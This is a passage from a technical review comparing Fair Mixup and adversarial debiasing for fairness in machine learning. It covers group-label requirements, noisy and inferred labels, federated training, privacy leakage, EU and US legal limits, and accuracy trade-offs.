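Halevy and colleagues ran the hardest test of Fair Mixup. They used US census data from the ten most populous states in four years, which gave 40 datasets. For each dataset, they trained models to predict whether people were employed and, separately, whether they earned more than their state's median income. They ran 13 training methods ten times on each of the resulting 80 tasks. The groups were disabled people, racial groups and the disabled members of each racial group. There were up to 81 groups at once, and up to 55 of them each made up no more than 0.25% of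 the population.

Halevy and colleagues measured fairness by *multicalibration*, which requires scores to match actual outcomes within every group. If a model gives some disabled people scores averaging 0.63, about 63% of them should be employed. They sorted each group's scores into bands 0.1 wide and compared the average score in each band with the share of positive outcomes. The model's calibration violation is the largest difference in any band of any group.

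Their summary score averages the percentage increase in balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on positive and negative examples) and the percentage decrease in the calibration violation, both relative to ordinary training. A positive score means an improvement on average. The table covers two of their five selections of groups.

| Method | Employment: all groups | Employment: disabled people | Income: all groups | Income: disabled people |
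|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced batches only | −2.69 | 2.08 | −3.04 | −12.29 |
| Plain mixup | 2.89 | −23.20 | 1.22 | 3.20 |
| Balanced mixup within outcomes | −2.54 | 4.45 | −3.39 | −12.09 |
| Fair Mixup, demographic parity | −3.41 | 3.84 | −3.34 | −10.11 |
| Fair Mixup, equalized odds | −2.26 | 1.73 | −3.55 | −11.12 |
| Calibration after training | 8.31 | −15.28 | 9.87 | −17.82 |
| Plain mixup, then calibration | 10.36 | −29.27 | 11.64 | −11.37 |

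Fair Mixup had a positive score in only one of the ten combinations of task and groups. In that one, the task was employment and the only group was disabled people, who made up about 15% of those records. This is close to the setting it was designed for, with one large group and everyone outside it. In the other nine combinations, every version of Fair Mixup did worse than ordinary training. Plain mixup did better than ordinary training in those nine, but scored −23.20 in the one where Fair Mixup's score was positive.

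That last figure is doubtful. Plain mixup lowered balanced accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a score of −23.20 implies that the calibration violation rose by about 45%. But the raw results in Halevy and colleagues' extended version give the same violation, 0.121, for plain mixup and ordinary training. They also suggest that Fair Mixup reduced the violation only slightly, to 0.117 for the demographic parity version.

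The results for many groups have a different weakness, which is that part of the violation measured in the smallest groups is due to chance. The smallest group in each employment dataset had 28.5 members on average, so some bands must contain very few people. If a band contains only one person, with a score of 0.67 and no job, the violation is 0.67. Ordinary training had almost the same violation, 0.674, when the employment models were tested on all groups.

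To find out why Fair Mixup did badly, Halevy and colleagues tested its components separately:

- **Balanced batches** alone did worse than ordinary training in nine of the ten combinations. Halevy and colleagues suggest that limiting each batch to the size of a small group leaves the model with fewer people from the majority to learn from. Laakom and colleagues found that balancing helped, but they had two groups, tested much smaller datasets and measured the demographic parity gap.
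- **Blending** was the most useful component, according to Halevy and colleagues, because plain mixup did well without balancing. Yet adding blends within each outcome class to balanced batches changed the score by less than 2.5 points in every combination, so blending did little to offset the harm from balancing.
- **The fairness penalty** had no consistent effect. Using it on the blends instead of an ordinary prediction loss sometimes raised the score and sometimes lowered it.

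Fair Mixup was also at a disadvantage because its usual penalties are not designed to improve calibration, and demographic parity can conflict with calibration. In the loan example, the groups' base rates are 0.6 and 0.4. If both groups have an average score of 0.5, scores are on average 0.1 too low in the first group and 0.1 too high in the second, so at least one score band in each group must be off by 0.1 or more. Halevy and colleagues did not report whether Fair Mixup closed the gaps it was trained to close.

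Halevy and colleagues tried two new versions of the penalty that compare prediction errors between groups, and these did no better overall. But the new penalties only require the errors to be equal, so a model that is equally wrong about both groups would satisfy them. They also tried only two fairness weights, 0.25 and 0.5, and chose between them using one state and year, so the study doesn't provide a full trade-off curve for Fair Mixup.

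## Which group labels each method needs, and when

Both methods need group labels for training and testing. Neither needs them at prediction time, unless the developer makes the group one of the model's inputs. The methods differ in how they treat training examples without a group label and in the kinds of protected attribute they can handle.

| | Fair Mixup | Adversarial debiasing |
|---|---|---|
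| What the labels do in training | Decide who is blended with whom | Serve as the answers the adversary tries to guess |
| Needed for every training example? | Yes, as published | No, only for the adversary's examples |
| Outcome labels needed alongside? | For equalized odds and equality of opportunity, not for demographic parity | The same |
| Needed to choose among trained models? | Yes, if the choice takes the gap into account | The same |
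| Needed at prediction time? | Only if the group is an input | Only if the group is an input |
| Needed in testing? | Yes | Yes |
| Kinds of attribute | Binary; more groups require several comparisons | Binary, categorical or continuous |

A lender can't know whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so it has no outcome labels for them. If it knows their groups, it can still include these applicants in the fairness term for demographic parity, but not in the one for equalized odds, which requires outcome labels.

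### Fair Mixup: labels decide the pairs

On the Adult dataset, Chuang and Mroueh used batches of 500 men and 500 women for demographic parity, and 250 people from each combination of sex and income for equalized odds. High-earning women are the rare combination. They made up 590 of the 16,281 people (3.6%) in Zhang and colleagues' test set, while low-earning men made up 47%. If the training data have similar proportions, drawing 250 people from each combination uses each high-earning woman about 13 times as often as each low-earning man. The model can then fit those few women very closely, and more batches don't add new ones.

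Sampling equal numbers also affects the scores if the prediction loss uses the same batch. Half the people in an equalized odds batch are high earners, compared with 24% of the test set, so the scores will be too high to read as probabilities. The share of high earners rises from 11% to 50% among women and from 30% to 50% among men, so the distortion is greater for women. This tends to narrow the gap in average scores even without a penalty.

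A developer could avoid the distortion by computing the prediction loss on an ordinary batch and using a balanced batch only for the path penalty. The ordinary batch could then include people without group labels, since the prediction loss doesn't use them. Chuang and Mroueh did not try this, so their results don't show how few group labels Fair Mixup could work with.

If a combination has fewer members than its share of the batch, the developer can draw the same people repeatedly or make the batch smaller. Halevy and colleagues compared these options on census data from California. For demographic parity, they got the best results by repeating members of the smallest groups. For equalized odds, they limited the draw to the size of the group.

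Neither repeating members nor using a smaller batch makes up for having too few people in a group. If a group has 28 members whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, their average has a standard error of about 0.06, whether the batch contains each of them once or ten times. A smaller batch avoids the repetition, but each update then uses fewer people from the larger group too. If a combination has no members, Fair Mixup has no path to penalise.

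In the Jigsaw dataset, the group label records whom a comment mentions. Chuang and Mroueh used only the 22,835 comments that mention Black or Asian people, about 1% of the collection. The other comments could have helped the model learn to recognise toxic language. An annotator can add this kind of label by reading the comment, without asking the commenter for personal information. But a single binary label can't represent a comment that mentions both groups.

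### Adversarial debiasing: labels are the adversary's targets

In adversarial debiasing, the group label appears only in the adversary's loss. Beutel and colleagues made use of this by training on two sums:

prediction loss over all training examples + adversary's loss over a labelled subset

Each training step used 32 examples from the whole training set for the predictor and 32 from the subset with group labels for the adversary. Examples without group labels still helped to train the encoder and the predictor.

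They tested this on Adult with labelled subsets of 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 people. Without an adversary, the model was 82.3% accurate. The share of people it classified as high earners differed between men and women by 19.1 percentage points. Its accuracy also differed between men and women, by 10.8 points among low earners and 5.9 points among high earners.

In most cases, a subset of only 500 people, or 1.5% of the training data, significantly affected these gaps. Small subsets still had a strong effect in what Beutel and colleagues considered one of the more conservative cases, where the adversary saw only low earners, half of them women. This is encouraging for anyone who has to pay for labels, but the evidence comes from one dataset and a network with a single hidden layer.

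Using a small subset also means repeating each example more often. Over 100,000 steps, the adversary trained on each of its 500 examples about 6,400 times, while the predictor trained on each of its own roughly 100 times. A larger adversary might memorise the 500 people instead of learning what reveals a person's sex in general, and the encoder would then learn to hide the wrong information.

#### Why balanced subsets worked better

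Subsets with equal numbers of men and women improved fairness more, probably in part because the adversary gains more from learning what distinguishes the groups. In a subset with the full dataset's proportions, it can be right for two-thirds of the people by always guessing "male".

This is probably only part of the explanation, because the effect is small. If 20% of men and 80% of women have a feature, knowing it lowers the adversary's best achievable log loss by 0.19 in a balanced subset and by 0.17 in one that is two-thirds men. Balanced subsets also contain more women, so the adversary has a better sample of the smaller group.

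Accuracy fell further with balanced subsets, so balancing may partly have the same effect as a larger fairness weight. To separate the effect of balancing from that of a larger weight, a developer would have to compare balanced and unbalanced subsets at the same accuracy.

Collecting a balanced subset can require many group labels. A subset of 2,000 high earners, half of them women, needs 1,000 high-earning women. They make up 3.6% of the population, so finding them by labelling people at random would take about 28,000 labels. But the developer usually already knows everyone's outcome label and can search only among high earners. About 15% of high earners are women, so this takes about 6,500 labels.

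#### Why unlabelled examples should stay in training

Jung, Chun and Moon (2021) report a result in *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels* that seems to contradict the finding that a few labels are enough. They tested FairHSIC, a fairness method that penalises statistical dependence on the group, on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs. When they kept group labels for only 10% of the images, training FairHSIC on those images alone produced a less fair classifier than ordinary training on all the images.

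In their comparison, Jung and colleagues discarded the examples without group labels, so the fairness method had to learn the task itself from a tenth of the data. Beutel and colleagues kept these examples for training the predictor and left them out only of the adversary's loss. The results suggest that a developer with few group labels should keep the unlabelled examples in the prediction loss. Jung and colleagues' own solution is to guess the missing labels, but some of the guesses may be wrong.

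### Labels for choosing and testing models

Using fewer group labels in training does not reduce the number needed for testing. Beutel and colleagues trained their adversary on as few as 500 people, but they measured the gaps on a test set of 8,140 people, all with a recorded sex.

A test on 500 randomly chosen people would have included about 18 high-earning women. If the model correctly identifies half of all such women, the rate measured on 18 of them has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. That is twice the 5.9-point gap among high earners when the model was trained without an adversary. For a small group, a developer may therefore need more labels to check the result than to train the adversary.

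Choosing a model also uses group labels. In Fairlearn, the developer passes these labels to the function that trains the model but not to the one that makes predictions. Fairlearn's tuning example also uses them to measure the gap between groups every 50 steps and decide whether to stop early. The example does this on the same people it uses for the final test, but a real project should use separate labelled sets for tuning and testing.

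### When the model needs the group as an input

A constructed example from Zhang and colleagues shows why a model might need the group label at prediction time. In the example, the measurement u equals the group label r plus random noise. The ordinary model's score was σ(0.7u + 0.7r) and the debiased model's was σ(0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6), where the function σ turns any number into a probability. The table compares the two models on three people.

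| Group r | Measurement u | Ordinary score | Debiased score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.57 |

The average of u is 0 in group 0 and 1 in group 1. The people in the top two rows are both 0.5 above their group's average, so the debiased model gives them the same score. In effect, it ranks people within their own group. The people in the top and bottom rows have the same measurement, but the model scores the person in group 1 lower because of the group label. The law may not allow a lender to do that.

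A logistic model whose only input is u can't achieve the same result. Its score is σ(au + b), where a and b are learned numbers. The distribution of u has the same shape in both groups but is one unit higher in group 1, so we can match each person in group 0 with someone in group 1 whose u is one unit higher. If a is positive, the person in group 1 always has the higher score, so group 1 has the higher average. If a is negative, group 1 has the lower average. The averages are equal only if a is 0, in which case everyone gets the same score.

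This argument requires the model to be logistic, but it holds however the developer trained the model, so it applies equally to Fair Mixup and gap regularisation. A more flexible model could use the distance between u and 0.5, which has the same distribution in both groups. But that distance doesn't show whether u is high or low, which is most of the information u contains about the outcome.

Leaving out r after training doesn't work either. If the deployed system enters 0.5 for everybody because it doesn't know their groups, the debiased score becomes σ(0.6u + 0.3). Before applying σ, the average for group 1 is 0.6 higher than for group 0. This difference is smaller than the ordinary model's 1.4, but the scores no longer satisfy demographic parity.

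Real datasets have many more inputs, and some of them can stand in for the group label, as hair length did in Lipton and colleagues' hiring example. A model may then achieve a small gap without the label as an input. How much accuracy it loses depends on the other inputs.

Published results don't always make clear whether the model takes the group label as an input. On Adult, Zhang and colleagues list sex among the features and say they used every column except the survey weight, so their near-equal error rates seem to come from a model that takes sex as an input. Fairlearn's example code also leaves sex among the input columns, although its prediction function has no separate argument for it. A developer who won't have the label at prediction time needs to remove that column before training, and may get different results.

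### Several categories and continuous attributes

An adversary can handle more than two groups with little change. It outputs a probability for each category instead of a single probability, and the predictor's update stays the same. *FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) notes that adversarial debiasing should therefore work with more than two groups, but the original paper did not test this. *FairSplit* lists Fair Mixup as limited to binary attributes.

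Small categories are still a problem for the adversary. If a category makes up 0.25% of the data, about 73% of random batches of 128 people contain none of its members. The adversary then learns little about that category and does little to make the predictor treat it fairly. A subset with equal numbers from each category would help, if each has enough members.

For a continuous attribute such as age, the adversary predicts a number. Fairlearn trains it with squared error, so its best prediction is the average age of people with a given score. It can therefore miss a disparity when the averages are equal. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.8 to equal numbers of 20-year-olds and 70-year-olds, and 0.4 to 45-year-olds. The average age is 45 at both scores, so the score doesn't improve the adversary's prediction, even though it reveals whether someone is 45. Dividing age into bands and treating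 them as categories would let the adversary detect the disparity.

Fairlearn chooses the loss based on the format of the group labels. It treats whole numbers and text as categories, but decimal numbers as a continuous attribute. If a file stores five racial groups as 1.0 to 5.0, Fairlearn will train the adversary to predict a meaningless average race.

Fair Mixup has no direct equivalent for continuous attributes such as age, so a developer has to divide people into age groups first. The variable t is only the proportion in a blend of two groups, although Chuang and Mroueh describe it as a continuous version of the protected attribute. Even if the path between people under 70 and people over 70 is flat, the model may still treat 25-year-olds and 65-year-olds differently.

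With several groups, Fair Mixup needs several paths. Connecting every pair takes 10 paths for five groups and 3,240 for 81. Halevy and colleagues instead compared each group with everyone outside it, which takes one path per group. If each group's average score matches the average for everyone outside it, it also matches the overall average, so all the groups have the same average.

They then combined the penalties by averaging the k largest. When k is 1, only the group with the largest penalty counts, and when k is at least the number of groups, they all count equally. They tried k = 1, 3, 40 and 100. On the employment task, k = 100 worked best for every version of Fair Mixup. There were never more than 81 groups, so the penalty was an average over all of them. Averaging over every group can hide a large disparity for one. If one of 81 groups has a penalty of 0.40 and the rest have none,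 the average is about 0.005.

Training also takes longer. Halevy and colleagues built each balanced batch around one group, so 81 groups required 81 times as many updates per pass as ordinary training. Splitting the batches by both group and outcome doubled the number of updates.

### Intersecting groups

A model can be fair on each protected attribute separately but not on their combinations. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of younger men, older men, younger women and older women. It approves all the younger men and older women and rejects everyone else. The approval rate is 50% for each sex and each age group, but 100% or 0% for each combination of sex and age.

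To prevent this, a developer can treat every combination as a separate category. AIF360's scikit-learn-style version of adversarial debiasing does this. With two sexes and the five racial categories in Adult, the adversary has to distinguish ten groups. The toolkit's original version uses one privileged and one unprivileged group instead, so the adversary only has to distinguish those two, and disparities within either group can remain.

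The number of combinations grows quickly, and many will have few members. Defrance and colleagues note that calculating a fairness measure for every small group may be impossible. They describe the alternative of enforcing fairness on each attribute separately, which requires fewer people per group but would accept the lender's decisions in the example above. Fair Mixup can do either by adding a path for each group or combination, and adversarial debiasing can do either by changing what the adversary predicts. With both methods, a combination with only a handful of labelled people provides little training data, and the developer cannot reliably check the result.

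## When group labels are missing, wrong or legally restricted

Fair Mixup and adversarial debiasing both treat recorded group labels as correct, but real labels contain errors. Wu, Lin and colleagues point out in *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) that survey respondents may hide their group for fear of discrimination, and that some image datasets use labels predicted by a model. Some developers have no labels at all, or no legal right to collect them.

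### Random errors make a model look fairer

Suppose groups 0 and 1 are equally large, with average scores of 0.60 and 0.40, and a random 20% of the group labels are wrong. The people the lender has labeled group 0 are then 80% group 0 and 20% group 1, so their average score is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.56. The people labeled group 1 average 0.44. The lender therefore measures a gap of 0.12, when the true gap is 0.20.

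When 20% of the group labels are wrong, 64% of the pairs in Fair Mixup run from group 0 to group 1 as intended, 4% run the other way, and 32% contain two people from the same group. If the average score changes steadily between the true groups and stays flat within each group, the path penalty is 0.64 × 0.20 − 0.04 × 0.20 = 0.12, the same as the measured gap. If the score dips between members of the same group, the same-group pairs can also add a penalty unrelated to differences between the groups.

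In adversarial debiasing, wrong labels leave the adversary with less to learn. Suppose the lender approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other. Knowing the decision lowers the adversary's best possible log loss by 0.020 with correct labels, but by only 0.007 when 20% of the labels are flipped. That reduction shrinks by almost two-thirds, while the measured gap in approval rates shrinks by two-fifths.

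| Labels flipped | Measured gap | Adversary's best advantage (log loss) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| 10% | 0.16 | 0.013 |
| 20% | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| 30% | 0.08 | 0.003 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

Random errors in fewer than 50% of group labels weaken both methods but do not misdirect them. The measured gap and the best adversary's advantage are each a fixed fraction of their true values, so they reach zero only when the true values do. A developer can partly compensate with a larger fairness weight, but any target based on the recorded labels is too lenient. With 20% errors, a model that just meets a target of 0.03 has a true gap of 0.05.

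Wrong labels distort the measured gap more when one group is small. If group 1 makes up 10% of applicants and 20% of all labels are wrong, fewer than a third of the people labeled as group 1 belong to it. A true gap of 0.20 is then measured as 0.06.

A tester who knows the error rate can correct for the shrinkage. If the groups are the same size and 20% of the labels are wrong, the tester divides the measured gap by 0.6. But the result depends heavily on the assumed error rate. A measured gap of 0.12 implies a true gap of 0.15 if 10% of the labels are wrong and 0.30 if 30% are.

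### Labels inferred from names and addresses

A lender without group labels may try to infer them from names and addresses. This is possible because other features carry much of the same information as the protected attribute, which is also why deleting that attribute fails. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) measures how much information these features carry by training a classifier to predict the attribute from them. It then calculates how often the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. A result of 0.5 means the features reveal nothing, and 1 means they separate the groups completely. This measurement requires true group labels for some people.

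Errors in inferred labels are not random. They fall on people whose names or neighbourhoods are unusual for their group, and the model may treat those people differently from the rest. Here is an invented case with two neighbourhoods of 100 applicants each:

| Neighbourhood | Group 0 approved | Group 1 approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 50 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 50 of 100 |
| South | 20 of 20 | 30 of 80 | 50 of 100 |
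| Both | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 100 of 200 |

A lender that assigns everyone in the north to group 0 and everyone in the south to group 1 labels 80% of applicants correctly. It measures an approval gap of zero, although the true gap is 0.40. If the same share of labels had been wrong at random, it would have measured 0.24. Neither gap regularisation nor an adversary that sees only the decisions would change this lender's decisions, because approval rates are equal in the north and south. Real disparities are rarely this neat, but the example shows that the error rate alone is not enough to judge how far to trust a measured gap.

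In *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* (2023), Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson class adversarial debiasing among the methods that assume accurate group labels, unlike noise-tolerant methods, which account for uncertainty in them. Yet some of the best-known adversarial experiments used inferred labels. For example, Elazar and Goldberg used tweets whose race labels other researchers had predicted from location and wording. Their results therefore show how well adversarial training hides the inferred label, which may not be the same as hiding race.

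### Experiments with wrong labels

Wu and colleagues tested what happens when the training labels are wrong, although they used neither Fair Mixup nor adversarial debiasing. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. They calculated it for every combination of groups, such as positive examples from women against negative examples from men. A model's *violation* is the largest difference between any of these values and the overall AUC.

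On Adult and two other tabular datasets, they flipped between 10% and 50% of the group labels, trained each model three times and measured the violation with the original labels. These are the average violations on Adult:

| Training method | 10% flipped | 30% flipped | 50% flipped | Overall AUC at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 0.079 | 0.080 | 0.077 | 0.913 |
| Penalty on differences between groups | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.037 | 0.901 |
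| Training for the worst-off combination | 0.035 | 0.037 | 0.038 | 0.901 |
| Wu and colleagues' method | 0.033 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.898 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that conventional methods get worse as errors increase, but on Adult the results barely change between 10% and 50%. With two groups, flipping half the labels at random removes all information about who belongs to which. Yet in the last violation column, all three fairness methods still had less than half the violation of ordinary training. Some of their benefit must therefore come from something other than the labels, perhaps from fitting the data less closely, which may also be part of why Fair Mixup works.

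In further tests, Wu and colleagues flipped 60% to 90% of the labels and found that their method still worked. This is less impressive than it sounds because, with two groups, flipping 90% of the labels mostly swaps the groups' names and leaves the labels as informative as flipping 10% would.

The paper's own method uses an estimate of the error rate to consider every group composition that the errors could produce, not only the recorded one, and trains the model against the worst of them. The paper also proves that if a model is fair on the recorded groups, its fairness violation on the true groups is at most a certain distance between the recorded and true groups. If errors leave the group sizes unchanged, this distance is at most the chance that at least one of two people has a wrong label. With independent errors in 20% of labels, that is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. This limit is too loose to be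 very useful when the model with no fairness term has a violation below 0.09.

#### Labels predicted by CLIP

Wu and colleagues also trained detectors for deepfakes, which are AI-generated or manipulated videos and images. Nobody can verify the gender of a generated face, so the dataset's labels were uncertain. The researchers checked them with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. They compared each image with a phrase that named its recorded group and a phrase that denied it, and estimated that 2% of the labels were wrong.

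One baseline used CLIP's predictions as the group labels for training. The results below are for one detector on one dataset.

| Training | Overall AUC | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 0.933 | 0.0209 |
| Dataset's labels, no allowance for errors | 0.973 | 0.0100 |
| CLIP's labels | 0.973 | 0.0089 |
| Dataset's labels, allowing for 2% errors | 0.977 | 0.0061 |

CLIP's labels worked about as well as the dataset's own when training did not allow for errors. Training that allowed for errors did better than either, but the paper doesn't report the spread over repeated runs, so small differences may be due to chance. The test labels were also uncertain. Wu and colleagues repeated the test with a different detector and with labels that people had corrected. All the violations were slightly smaller, and the five methods in that comparison ranked in the same order.

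This is encouraging for labels inferred from photographs, where a model has much of the same visual information as a human annotator. However, it provides little evidence about race inferred from a surname or address, where errors are likely to be more common and less random.

### Training without group labels

Some methods, including plain mixup, use no group labels in training. Some of these methods look for people for whom the model performs poorly, on the assumption that they will include members of disadvantaged groups.

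Lahoti and colleagues proposed *adversarially reweighted learning* (ARL) in 2020. Like adversarial debiasing, ARL trains two models against each other. Its second model searches for regions of the data where the predictor makes large errors and gives the examples there more weight, rather than predicting anyone's group. The predictor then has to improve on those examples to lower its loss.

Three of the ten loan applicants have the largest loss: the repayer in group 1 who scored 0.4, and one defaulter in each group who scored 0.6. If other features linked these applicants, ARL would give all three more weight, whatever their group. This may help group 1, which has two of the three. But once every applicant has the correct score, ARL has no errors left to find, and the demographic parity gap is still 0.20. ARL aims to improve results for the worst-served group, so it would equalize approval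 rates only by coincidence.

Other researchers train for the worst case over all groups above a chosen minimum size, which requires no group labels. Wu and colleagues say that such methods are often less effective than those that use labels, but their deepfake results include an exception. They tested two detectors from Ju and colleagues (2024), one with group labels and one without, and the detector without labels had the smaller violation in six of eight comparisons. However, the labels were imperfect, and neither detector was designed to equalise AUC between groups.

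#### Using other attributes instead

A newer method relies on attributes that are not protected. Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information*, call it NPAD, for non-protected attribute-based debiasing. They worked with two collections of face photographs, each with 40 labelled attributes. To train a model that recognises big noses, for example, NPAD goes through these steps:

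1. Train an ordinary model for the task.
2. Measure how much its accuracy varies with each of the other attributes, such as hair colour, leaving out gender and age.
3. Choose the attribute with the largest variation, and possibly a second one that is statistically independent of the first.
4. Combine the chosen attributes with the outcome to form classes, such as "big nose, black hair". One attribute gives four classes and two give eight.
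5. Train the network's features so that images in the same class are close together and different classes are far apart, while a second loss discourages redundant filters.
6. Add a classifier that predicts the outcome from these features.

NPAD works best if the chosen attributes are related to the protected one. On CelebA, an ordinary model that predicted whether someone was wearing a necktie was correct for 82.0% of men and 99.9% of women. NPAD with two attributes raised accuracy for men to 91.5% and left accuracy for women unchanged. A version that used gender labels reached 91.3% for men. The second attribute was moderately correlated with gender (0.42, where 1 is a perfect association). In the sideburns task, the second attribute had almost no correlation with gender (0.02), and adding it slightly widened the accuracy gap between men and women.

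Majumdar and colleagues needed gender labels to calculate those correlations. A developer without any could choose an unhelpful attribute and not find out.

They also report better results with NPAD than with ARL. Averaged over the attributes in one dataset, the accuracy gap between men and women was 9.4 percentage points with ARL and 7.35 with NPAD, which was also more accurate overall. ARL was at a disadvantage because it received fixed features from ordinary models, whereas NPAD could retrain part of the network that produced them.

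Equal accuracy across groups can conflict with the goals of Fair Mixup and adversarial debiasing. When the task was to detect bangs (a fringe), a model with ordinary training predicted "no bangs" for every face. Its equality-of-opportunity gap was therefore zero, but its accuracy differed by 10.7 points between men and women. NPAD with two attributes reduced the difference in accuracy to 0.1 points, but it recognised bangs in 67% of the men who had them and 80% of the women, a gap of 13 points. The NPAD model is far more useful, but a developer who had to satisfy equality of opportunity would still need to reduce that gap.

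All of these methods still need group labels for testing. Majumdar and colleagues left gender and age out of training but used both to evaluate every model. Without such labels, a developer can show that a model does better on the examples it handled worst, but not that it treats men and women alike.

### Labels that organisations cannot pool

Sometimes the labels exist but are spread over several organisations, such as banks, that can't share their records. Each bank could use Fair Mixup on its own data, but one with few customers from group 1 would estimate that end of the path poorly. A model that is fair for one bank's customers may also be unfair for other banks' customers. *AFed* proves an upper bound on the fairness gap in the combined population. The bound grows with the difference between each group's local data and its data across all the organisations, so closing the local gap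 doesn't guarantee a small gap overall.

*AFed* therefore uses the shared generator to create an artificial counterpart from the other group for each real person, blends the two, and applies Fair Mixup's penalty to the blends. To make this possible, each organisation trains an encoder whose features predict both the outcome and the group. It sends model weights, not records, to a central server.

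A feature adversary is trained to remove group information from the features, but *AFed* is designed to keep it. Without the extra task of predicting the group, the encoder would mix the groups together and the generator could not match features to groups. Removing that task lowered performance.

The penalty formula printed in the paper has no absolute value, so anyone implementing the method should check it. The penalty is meant to flatten the path, but a signed slope would reward the model for favouring one side of each pair.

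The method has two versions. In the simpler one, the server trains the generator using only the organisations' group classifiers, so most of the artificial examples clearly belong to one group and few are hard to classify. In the other, each organisation also trains a model to distinguish artificial features from real ones, which takes more computing but gives more varied examples. When only a fifth of the organisations took part in each round, the simpler version brought little improvement, but the low participation hardly affected the other version.

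On three face photograph datasets, the second version had a much better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than Fair Mixup trained on all the data in one place. This is surprising because Fair Mixup had access to every real example, so the advantage must come from something else, such as the generated examples or the extra task. The experiments simulated only five organisations by dividing up public datasets.

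*AFed* does not reduce the number of labels required, since each organisation still needs them for its own people. It also does not guarantee privacy. The organisations share classifiers and generators that they trained on group labels, and *AFed* leaves combining privacy with fairness to future work.

### What a trained model can reveal

A trained model may leak group labels even if nobody shares them. In *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied whether models reveal that a person was in the training data and which group the person belongs to. They tested five fairness methods on three face photo datasets, with more than 400 models in total.

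Models trained for fairness usually leaked less than ordinary ones under existing tests. For a model that detected smiles, training with Fair Mixup reduced the accuracy of guessing gender from the scores from 56.5% to 47.5%, no better than chance. Gender remained easy to guess from the internal features, with accuracy falling only from 83.4% to 82.9%. This fits Fair Mixup's penalty, which applies to the average score and does not require the features to hide the group.

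However, Tian and colleagues found a greater risk when an outsider can see the scores of both the original model and its fairer replacement. Fairness training changes scores differently depending on a person's group and whether they were in the training data, so comparing the two scores can help reveal who was in that data. When a company corrects a model already in use, customers may still have the old scores.

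### What the law allows

The law may treat collecting a group label, training with it and using it in a decision as separate questions.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers both collecting group labels and training on them. Article 9 prohibits processing special categories of personal data, including data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Sex and age are not special categories, but they are still personal data and need an ordinary legal basis. Developers will therefore usually find it easier to train a model to reduce a gap between men and women than a gap between ethnic groups. Inferring ethnicity from surnames is unlikely to avoid Article 9, because the inferred labels are also data about ethnic origin.

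The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and added Article 4a to the EU AI Act. The article provides a legal basis for processing special categories of data to detect and correct bias. According to the law firm DLA Piper, providers of high-risk systems may do this only as far as strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not achieve the aim effectively. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes the permission as exceptional. Apart from Article 4a and one other article, the Act leaves the GDPR unchanged, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

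The necessity test could affect the choice of method. If labels for a few hundred people are enough to train an adversary, a developer may struggle to justify collecting them for everyone. Testing is probably the easiest use to defend, because a developer can't measure a gap between real groups without knowing who is in them. A model that takes ethnicity as an input is much harder to fit under a provision for detecting and correcting bias, because it would require the label of every person it scores, for as long as it is in use.

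In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction on grounds that include race, sex and age (Federal Reserve, 2003). Under Regulation B, a lender also may not ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex unless another rule requires the information. FDIC's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* lists a few other exceptions. The ban on questions does not cover age, although discrimination by age is generally unlawful.

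Lenders must collect information about applicants for certain home loans, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau explains in its rule on Regulation B and mortgage reporting (CFPB, 2017). A mortgage lender may therefore have group labels that a credit card company is not allowed to request. For non-mortgage credit, the Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity* rule of 2003 kept the ban on asking but let lenders collect the data for self-tests of their own compliance. This exception covers testing a model more clearly than training one.

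A lender that holds group labels lawfully may still face legal limits on how it uses them. If race or sex is a model input, two otherwise identical applicants can get different scores because of it, which most clearly conflicts with the ban on discrimination. A model that used the labels only in its training loss would give those applicants the same score. But it can still favour or penalise people through features that stand in for the group, as the classifier in Lipton and colleagues' hiring example did with hair length, so leaving the label out of the inputs is not a complete legal defence.

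## What each method costs in accuracy

Closing the gap between groups usually makes some predictions less accurate. Some of this loss can come from the data, whichever method the developer uses. The rest depends on the method, its settings and how well the training goes.

### When some loss is unavoidable

With unequal base rates, demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, turned this observation into a lower bound on errors. If a model's decisions satisfy demographic parity, then

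error rate in group 0 + error rate in group 1 ≥ difference in base rates

If 60% of a group would repay a loan and the lender approves only 50%, it wrongly rejects at least 10% of the group. In general, a group's error rate is at least the difference between its base rate and its approval rate. Demographic parity gives both groups the same approval rate, so if their base rates differ, the lender must make errors in at least one group.

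For the ten loan applicants, the base rates are 0.6 and 0.4, so the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 0.2. If the lender approves three of the five people in each group, it can classify everyone in group 0 correctly but must approve one defaulter in group 1. If it approves only two in each group, it must reject one repayer in group 0 but can classify everyone in group 1 correctly. The sum is 0.2 in both cases, so the bound does not determine which group has the errors.

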